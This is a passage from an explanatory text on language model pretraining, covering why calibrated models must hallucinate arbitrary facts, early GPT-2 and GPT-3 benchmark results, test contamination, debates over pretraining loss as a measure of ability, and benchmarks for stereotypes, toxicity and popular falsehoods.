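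A model could escape the bound by having a large δ, but minimizing cross-entropy loss pushes δ toward zero. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached even a local minimum. This is the same argument as in the pronoun example, applied to a large group of statements instead of one word.

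OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended answers are harder to check because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. On four sets of questions, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers propose that a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by taking some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. They have proved some steps of this explanation, and others remain conjectures. The explanation also requires that the model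 can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. That would explain why the models were no longer well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first.

### Estimating how often a model has to guess

The bound depends on how many facts are unlearnable, which can be estimated from the training text using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this method to estimate how much of a subject the training text has missed.

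For language models, the corresponding number is the singleton rate, sr: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, about 20% of new questions from the same source will be about people the text has never mentioned. The model will get nearly all of those wrong, so its error rate will be about 20%. With 100 million birthday statements and a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18%. With only 1,000 statements, the term containing N is larger than one, so the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method whose error rate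 is no more than about 20% when N is large, so the estimate is close to correct for their simplified setting. They expect more errors in practice because real text contains mistakes and real questions come in unfamiliar forms.

The singletons matter because their number indicates how many birthdays the model has never seen. This does not mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model may well memorise a birthday it saw once.

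The result covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear with scale. According to Kalai and Vempala, there is also no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent book and article titles, since real titles usually appear many times, on CVs and in indexes. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of the invented titles.

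More text may not help much with arbitrary facts, because in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection becomes. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a related result that doesn't require calibration. If a model gives some probability to statements outside its training text, and nothing in the text distinguishes the true ones from the much more numerous false ones, it will produce falsehoods with high probability. More training data alone doesn't eliminate them.

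*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on models that predict each item from just the previous one. Miao and Kearns trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50%. The error rate could stay below the share of facts that appeared once because the lower bound on the error rate subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

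They then made calibration worse on purpose by training a small transformer, T5-Small, on made-up biographies and repeating 5% of them ten times late in training. The model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and wrote them more often, so its false statements fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, false statements fell by only 8–10%, and only if the repetition came early. The models were small and the facts artificial, but the trade-off between calibration and false statements matches the one in the theorem.

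### The model that always says "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination isn't inevitable for every possible model. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free training set. But both predict text poorly. The first gives zero probability to everything else that people write, so its loss is infinite. The second also has infinite loss on new text, because it gives zero probability to any sentence that isn't in its training set.

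After "was born on", the training text nearly always has a date. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of log 365, or 5.9 nats. Giving 99% to "I don't know" and spreading the remaining 1% over the dates gives a loss of 10.5 nats. Next-token prediction therefore rewards guessing even when the model cannot predict which date is right. A model will produce "I don't know" about as often as writers do at the same point in a text, and writers rarely begin a sentence about a birthday and end it with, to use Kalai and Vempala's example, "actually never mind, I have no idea".

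Kalai and Vempala illustrate the conflict between predicting text and stating facts with a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes the whole sentence unprompted is almost certainly producing a false statement. Both uses draw on the same probabilities, which pretraining optimises for predicting text, as the keyboard does. Later training can teach a model to abstain more often, but it makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

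### Copying, overextension and invention

A model can arrive at an unwanted output by three routes, and a developer would have to deal with each differently.

In faithful copying, the text contains the unwanted pattern and the model reproduces it about as often as it appears there. The 80% for "she" is an example, and so are popular myths. Removing or rebalancing the text should help here.

Overextension means applying a pattern where it doesn't hold. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Because both end in "out of", the model makes the same prediction for "her mind" and "his mind", and will be wrong at least half the time, even if all its training sentences were correct. Modern models can use far more context,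 but they don't always do so. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models asked whether a conclusion follows from a premise may rely on whether the conclusion appeared in their pretraining data. The surgeon riddle is another example of overextension. A better model, or text with more exceptions to the pattern, could correct such errors.

Language models invent facts when there is no pattern to learn, as with a birthday they haven't seen. Removing false statements from the training data can't prevent this, since the theorem already assumes there are none. Careless filtering could make it worse by deleting repeated mentions of a fact, which is why Miao and Kearns question the common practice of removing all duplicates. Looking the fact up or declining to answer does help.

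Researchers often can't tell from the output alone why a model produced it. A wrong birthday may be invented or copied from a typing error in the training text. If a model writes "she" about a nurse of unknown sex, it may be reproducing how often the training text refers to nurses as women, but if the story has already said that the nurse is someone's brother, the model is applying that pattern where it doesn't fit. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the prompt and preferably the training text as well.

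### Careful and careless writers

Context can address much of this problem, because the frequencies that a model matches depend on the context. A good predictor learns that medical textbooks and joke forums continue the same sentence differently, instead of learning one average writer. A model that can predict careless writers can also predict careful ones, and the user only has to make clear which kind they want.

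Suppose careful writers repeat the myth about using a tenth of our brains 2% of the time when the subject comes up, and careless writers do so 90% of the time. If a page looks like a neurology textbook and has only a 1% chance of being by a careless writer, an ideal predictor gives the myth

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.03

This is the mixture formula from in-context learning, with kinds of writer in place of tasks. In this case, the myths in the training text do little harm and may even help the model recognise carelessly written pages.

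The reply works less well for stereotypes, because careful writers may also use "she" for 80% of the nurses they describe and be right about every one. It also doesn't stop a model from inventing facts. A careful biographer who writes "was born on" has usually looked up the date, so a model that imitates careful biographers will also write a date, but without having looked anything up. Asking for a more authoritative style could make "I don't know" less likely.

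The model also has to recognise careful writers without labels identifying them. It can use vocabulary, layout and agreement with other pages as clues, but confident but mistaken writing may share many of a textbook's features.

Often the prompt doesn't establish who is speaking. If someone types only "How much of our brains do we use?", the predictor must rely on how common each kind of writer is after such a question. If 30% are careless, the probability of the myth is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 28%. Greedy decoding would avoid the myth here, but if 80% were careless, it would produce the myth every time. *Transcendence* shows that a model that simply samples from such a mixture can't outperform the best expert it imitates, even if it has learned to predict that expert perfectly.

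Labels that identify the source would reduce the uncertainty. In the artificial languages of *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), each document follows one of two sets of rules at each of five levels, so a full set of labels narrows 32 possible grammars to one. Most questions to a language model arrive without such labels, so the first sentence of the answer serves as evidence of the source instead. If 30% of writers are careless, a model that happens to draw the myth should then give a 95% probability to the writer being careless (0.27 / 0.284), and it will predict the rest of the answer accordingly.

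## Tests of trained models on tasks they were never taught

Researchers have to test whether gradient descent produces a model that can translate or answer questions. They usually give the model a zero-shot or few-shot prompt and score its continuation.

### GPT-2's first attempts

Radford and colleagues ran the founding tests of this kind in 2019. They trained four models on WebText, their collection of about 8 million web pages (40 gigabytes of text). They excluded all Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. The models had 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion weights, and the largest was GPT-2.

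In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a sentence that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, compared with 19% for earlier language models. Most of its mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence was about to end, so these predictions were reasonable even though they counted as errors. When the researchers filtered out very common words, which rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose to 63.2%.

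Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's reading comprehension on CoQA, a set of documents with conversations about them. The prompt contained a document, the conversation so far and the cue "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, while people score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question–answer pairs. But its answers showed that it often relied on simple retrieval heuristics, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. That heuristic often gives the right answer, so the score probably overstates how much GPT-2 understood.

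"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested whether GPT-2 could summarize news articles by putting "TL;DR:" after each one. People online often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a text. GPT-2's summaries scored an average of 21.4 on ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2 also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

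The summaries were close to useless, but removing the cue lowered their score by 6.4 points. The articles were the same with and without the cue, so those few characters had changed what the model was doing. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 had learned something about summarising as a task.

For translation, the prompt listed pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new sentence and an equals sign. On BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. Word-by-word substitution scored slightly higher than GPT-2 into French, and the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5 into English. Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had tried to remove non-English pages from its training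 data. They attribute its better score into English to its skill at writing English, which would help it turn a few recognised words into a plausible sentence.

GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in Natural Questions when its prompt included sample questions and answers. The smallest version of the model did no better than the 1.0% scored by a program that gives the most common answer to each type of question. On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. Its confident mistakes include naming California as the largest US state by land area and Peter Dinklage as the actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones*. Both answers are famous examples of the right kind, a US state and an actor in the series.

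Radford and colleagues described this performance as "far from use-able". The result still mattered because one model, trained only to predict text, could make some attempt at all these tasks, and because the larger models did better.

### From GPT-3 to recent base models

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, with up to several dozen solved examples in the prompt. It scored 85 F1 on CoQA and 32.6 BLEU on translation into French. On Natural Questions, it scored 14.6% without examples and 29.9% with them. About 7% of GPT-3's training words were not English, so size alone doesn't explain why it translated into French better than GPT-2. GPT-3 also got about 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so the model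 can't have copied most of its answers from there. But it got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, which suggests that it had not learned a general method of addition.

Few-shot prompts, which include a few solved examples, are still a standard way to test base models. *Lecture 12*, a lecture on model evaluation, describes prompts with five solved examples as standard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and prompts with eight as standard for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A tester can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, or let it write an answer and check for an exact match.

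Scores on these tests are now very high. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Alibaba's largest Qwen3 base model scored 87.8% on MMLU and 94.4% on GSM8K, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's base model scored 92.1% on GSM8K. Neither model had yet gone through post-training.

Better training text accounts for much of this progress, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest training runs used far less computation than any commercial model, so the proportions may be different for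 the largest models. If the text matters this much, we need to know what it contains before we treat a high score as evidence of an ability that nobody taught.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training text. If someone has posted a test online with its answers, a model trained on that page can do well by remembering it. Training is meant to improve a model's predictions of this text, so a score on a contaminated test may be no evidence of how well the model would answer new questions.

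Radford and colleagues checked whether text from the test sets also appeared in WebText by recording every run of eight words in WebText and looking for the same runs in the test sets. They stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a very large set, with an error rate of at most one in 100 million. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word runs in common language-modelling tests also occurred in WebText, less than the 5.9% that occurred in the tests' own training sets.

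They then looked at how much the overlap had helped:

- **CoQA:** About 15% of the news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Over the whole test the gain was between 0.5 and 1 point. The questions and answers themselves were not in WebText, because CoQA came out after the last pages had gone in.
- **LAMBADA:** Without any of the overlapping passages, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.
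- **Winograd Schema Challenge:** This test has 273 problems about what an ambiguous word refers to. Ten shared an eight-word run with WebText, and in only one did the surrounding text give away the answer.

Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap between the training and test data gave a small but consistent benefit. That seems right for copied text, but an eight-word match can miss a paraphrased question and will certainly miss a translated one.

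A developer who finds copies of test questions in the training text may still be unable to remove them. A bug in the filtering for GPT-3 left some overlaps in the training text, and Brown and colleagues reported that retraining the model would have cost too much, so they compared scores with and without the suspect questions instead.

A test can also favour a model even if none of its questions leaked into the training text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' few-shot accuracy rose with the frequency of a test's terms in their pretraining text. A model may have learned a real skill but apply it better to familiar words. Removing leaked questions doesn't remove this advantage, so a model's score on a popular subject may not carry over to an obscure one.

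### How much supervision a modern corpus contains

The title of the GPT-2 paper called language models "unsupervised" learners. That was reasonable in 2019, because most of the task demonstrations in WebText were accidental and none of its links were newer than December 2017, years before ChatGPT.

People have since posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, and web scrapes collect them. Each transcript contains instructions followed by responses, which is almost exactly the data a developer would use to teach a model to follow instructions. The chatbots that wrote the responses had been trained on human demonstrations and preferences, so some human supervision now reaches base models indirectly, even if their developers never add any.

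Many developers also add question–answer data themselves, often in midtraining. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of training text, including textbooks, question–answer pairs and instructions. The training is still self-supervised in the narrow sense, but by the shared-optimum argument, adding a million question–answer pairs differs little in practice from supervised training on them.

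This problem is separate from contamination, because a midtraining set could teach a model to solve the kind of problem in a test without containing any of the test's questions. A base model's 94% on GSM8K shows that it can solve school mathematics problems, but is weak evidence that it learned to do so from ordinary web pages.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can avoid much of this by training only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages.

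Python did not exist in 1930, so one experiment used HumanEval, a Python programming test, to look for skills that the old training text could not have taught directly. It tested pairs of models at different sizes, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on modern text. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

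The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

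Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but the scoring makes copying with small changes look better than it is, because a model that produces the right edit in only 2% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. The result is better evidence that a model can copy and adapt an unfamiliar notation from a prompt. That is still interesting, because the theory that in-context learning selects among familiar kinds of document doesn't obviously cover documents in a programming language.

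They also gave talkie standard tests of knowledge, language and arithmetic. It did worse than its twin on average, but many of the questions would have made no sense to anyone in 1930. Dropping those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and arithmetic, so a model doesn't seem to need web pages, chat transcripts or modern question–answer data to learn these skills.

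Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes partly from different subject matter and partly from errors in the computer transcription of scanned old pages. In the transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "emerald green" became strings of stray letters and symbols. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

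Levine and colleagues call models like talkie "contamination-free by construction", but they also found that newer text had leaked into the training data. Some documents had the wrong date, and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers filtered the collection with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some of the newer text. When they asked talkie about the US president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. It also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

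This leakage matters a lot for claims that such a model can predict history, but less for the Python test, because a stray footnote about Roosevelt doesn't teach programming. However, a few misdated documents containing code might have been enough for talkie to learn to write the simple programs it produced.

### Whether a lower loss means more abilities

GPT-2's larger versions had a lower loss and did better on most tasks. If this relationship held in general, developers could use the loss to track everything a model learns, without needing to find uncontaminated tests. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies use the loss as a shared measure of progress. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

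According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI calls this measure log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. The three losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. These changes look small for such a large difference in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

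*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff who consider the company's internal code a very good test because they know it isn't public. This deals with direct contamination, but there are other ways for the loss to mislead:

- **Tokenizers:** The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a program divides the text. Suppose a file has a total loss of 200 nats. Divided into 250 tokens, it has an average loss of 0.8, and divided into 200 longer tokens it has an average loss of 1.0, although the predictions are equally good. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this.
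- **Training data:** A model trained on more code will probably predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss for this reason.
- **Size of the test:** OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it may have applied two years of accumulated research at once when it solved the problem. In that case, the faster fall is partly delayed improvement and a poor guide to the future rate.

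### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's reply from Anthropic accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues against using it alone as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

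| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored lower than o1 and o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

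Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against judging a finished assistant by its pretraining loss, but weaker evidence about what pretraining teaches, because the index measures models after post-training. OpenAI used heavy reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 don't do. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher.

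Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two influences in 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the improvement was not related to better prediction. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other material, which eases the worry about OpenAI's code-only test. But release date reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months, so the formula can't show what caused the rise.

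OpenAI's loss has dropped recently, but ability indices have shown no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that differences in how well models use additional output tokens may explain the gap. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token from a given text, so it doesn't reflect how much the model gains from writing out its reasoning. A new model could be much better at prediction but gain less than its predecessors from a long chain of reasoning.

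The way tests score answers can also hide progress. Suppose a base model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.50. If further training changes these to 0.35 and 0.40, its loss on the right option falls from 1.61 to 1.05, but it still chooses the wrong option. One more small improvement will make it choose the right one, and if many questions are near that point, the benchmark score will suddenly rise.

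Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum for its abilities, but no maximum. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could otherwise be very capable. The minimum is only rough, because a low average loss can hide failure at a rare task.

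## Tests of base models for stereotypes, abuse, falsehood and memorised text

There is no reference answer for how a model should continue "The woman worked as", as there is for a translation, so researchers who test for unwanted learning have to decide what counts as a stereotype or an insult. They often leave the scoring to another program. The results depend on these choices, as well as on the prompts and the decoding method.

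### Word associations

The earliest of these tests examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns these lists from which words appear near each other, so words with similar contexts get similar lists. *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant".

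Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). For each target word w,

s(w) = (average similarity of w to A) − (average similarity of w to B)

and the size of the effect is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all targets)

which can range from −2 to 2. In embeddings that came from a large web crawl, flowers and insects gave a d of 1.50. White Americans' names were closer to pleasant words than Black Americans' names were (1.41), and men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81).

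The test also showed that a skew can reflect real differences in the world. How strongly an occupation's name was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in that occupation in the US. No such statistic exists for the pleasantness of names, so that result presumably comes from how people write about those with the names.

People disagree about whether an accurate association is a bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) uses "bias" to mean a systematic pattern that reinforces social inequalities. By that definition, the occupation result can count as bias even though it is accurate, but it doesn't count if bias is a kind of error.

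Researchers later extended the test to representations of whole sentences. However, studies cited by Trhlik and colleagues found only a limited correlation between internal measures of bias and biased behaviour in tasks. The association test is therefore good evidence about the training text but weaker evidence about what a model will write.

### Choosing between two sentences

Most later stereotype tests use a model's probabilities. StereoSet gives the model a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. The bias score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so an unbiased model should score 50. CrowS-Pairs does the same with pairs of whole sentences. Neither test has the model generate text, so the decoding method can't affect the score.

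Trhlik and colleagues compared these scores with results on tests of grammar and world knowledge. They used 16 standard models and nine "BabyLMs", small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. More capable models had higher bias scores, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.83 in the two groups. This fits the theory, because a better predictor should pick up more of the regularities in its text. But the scoring alone would also produce some of the correlation, because a model that has learned nothing about language chooses at random and gets the ideal score of 50.

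Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with assistants. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The most aggressive setting had these effects on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RedditBias: preference for stereotypical sentences (50 is neutral) | 73.4 | 66.7 |
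| BBQ: stereotyped answers when the context doesn't settle the question (0 is best) | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| MMLU: accuracy on academic questions | 63.1% | 42.6% |

Compression seemed to make the model fairer on RedditBias but less fair on BBQ. The compressed model had probably become worse at telling the paired sentences apart, which moved its RedditBias score towards 50.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the test items in four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Many of the sentence pairs contained no recognisable stereotype, had grammatical errors or differed in more than the group they mentioned. A model could prefer one sentence of such a pair just because its words are more common. CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning from its developers that it may not be a good indicator of social bias.

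Trhlik and colleagues accept that each benchmark captures only part of a model's behaviour, so they still use both and average the scores to cover more of it. Averaging reduces random noise, but it can't correct a fault that both tests share, such as giving a perfect score to a model that knows nothing. Their use of the benchmarks is easier to defend because they mostly compare versions of the same model. A badly written pair affects both versions, so a difference between their scores can still be informative if their general ability is about the same.

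### Continuations about different groups

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 complete 60 prompts, such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". The prompts came from templates in which only the group changed. In their examples, GPT-2 wrote that a Black man worked as a pimp and that a White man worked as a police officer, a judge and a prosecutor.

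"The Woman Worked as a Babysitter: On Biases in Language Generation" scored GPT-2's continuations for regard, meaning how a text makes a person look, rather than sentiment, meaning how positive its words are. For example, a sentence saying that a woman was a pimp and her friend was happy contains a cheerful word but makes the woman look bad. The continuations showed lower regard for Black people than for White people and for gay people than for straight people.

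The templates make comparison easy but are unlike most real text. BOLD, a later test, uses 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) sampled three continuations of each opening from several pretrained models. Llama 3.1-8B produced abusive text for only 0.3% of the openings, and GPT-2 Large for 1.4%. These low rates are not surprising, because Wikipedia openings make encyclopaedic text likely. They also don't settle Sheng and colleagues' question, because a model could describe every woman as a babysitter without producing any abusive text. Prompts that name the group can also miss prejudice against a dialect, which researchers have found in assistants.

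### Abuse after harmless prompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models turn abusive even when the prompt doesn't mention any group. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from an open imitation of GPT-2's training set and cut each in half. Models continued each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. A commercial classifier called Perspective then estimated the probability that each text was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a text as toxic if that probability was at least 0.5.

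The figures below are the chances that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | After a toxic prompt | After a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, with a web label | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, with a Wikipedia label | 82% | 44% |

The rates for harmless prompts allow 25 attempts per prompt, so they are higher than the average risk on a single attempt. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would correspond to about 2.6% per attempt. Because prompts differ, the true average must be somewhat higher.

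More than a third of the 77,272 harmless prompts must have come from sentences that were toxic as a whole. To get enough abuse to study, Gehman and colleagues chose sentences so that Perspective rated half of them toxic, but it rated only 21,744 of the first halves, which served as prompts, toxic. A model that predicts well should sometimes continue the harmless opening of a toxic sentence with abuse. The test shows that models can do this without an abusive cue, but it overstates how often they would do so after a typical harmless sentence.

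Gehman and colleagues also found a likely source of the abusive output in GPT-2's training set. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, although Radford and colleagues had excluded some offensive Reddit forums. At least 63,000 of the documents had been shared on forums that Reddit later banned or restricted. GPT-1, which was trained on books with a high level of toxicity, produced the most abusive text of the models compared. These results are consistent with models faithfully copying what is in their training text, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparisons can't establish the cause.

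Both CTRL rows come from one model, which can take a label for the kind of text to write. With no other prompt, the Wikipedia label made abuse much less likely. When the model also had half a sentence to continue, the label made little difference, presumably because the half-sentence was stronger evidence about the kind of text.

Besides misjudging minority dialects, the classifier tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man". Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found a correlation of 0.83 for human-written text but only 0.65 for text generated by GPT-2.

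Perspective also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They then rescored text from 37 models on a public leaderboard. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output had not changed. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to score new and old models on the same version.

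Saglam and Kalogerias rescored everything for their comparison of newer models. They sampled three continuations of each of about 1,200 of the most challenging prompts, at a temperature of 0.1, and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic text. The rate was 63.9% for GPT-2 Large, 61.7% for Llama 3.1-8B, 58.8% for Gemma 2-2B and 29.5% for Qwen3-4B. Llama still showed the behaviour after five years of progress in pretraining, though Qwen's lower rate suggests that it varies a good deal with the training. With the same settings, Llama's rate on the Wikipedia openings was 0.3%, so the choice of prompts changed its result about two-hundredfold.

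The rate also depends on how text is sampled from the model. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and the number of attempts to 25, GPT-2 Large's rate rose to 99.1%. They changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Popular falsehoods

The theory predicts that a model will repeat a myth if the myth is common enough in its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests this with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Models answered with greedy decoding after a few unrelated trivia questions, and people judged whether each answer avoided stating anything false.

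The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful, although scores on most tests rise with model size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

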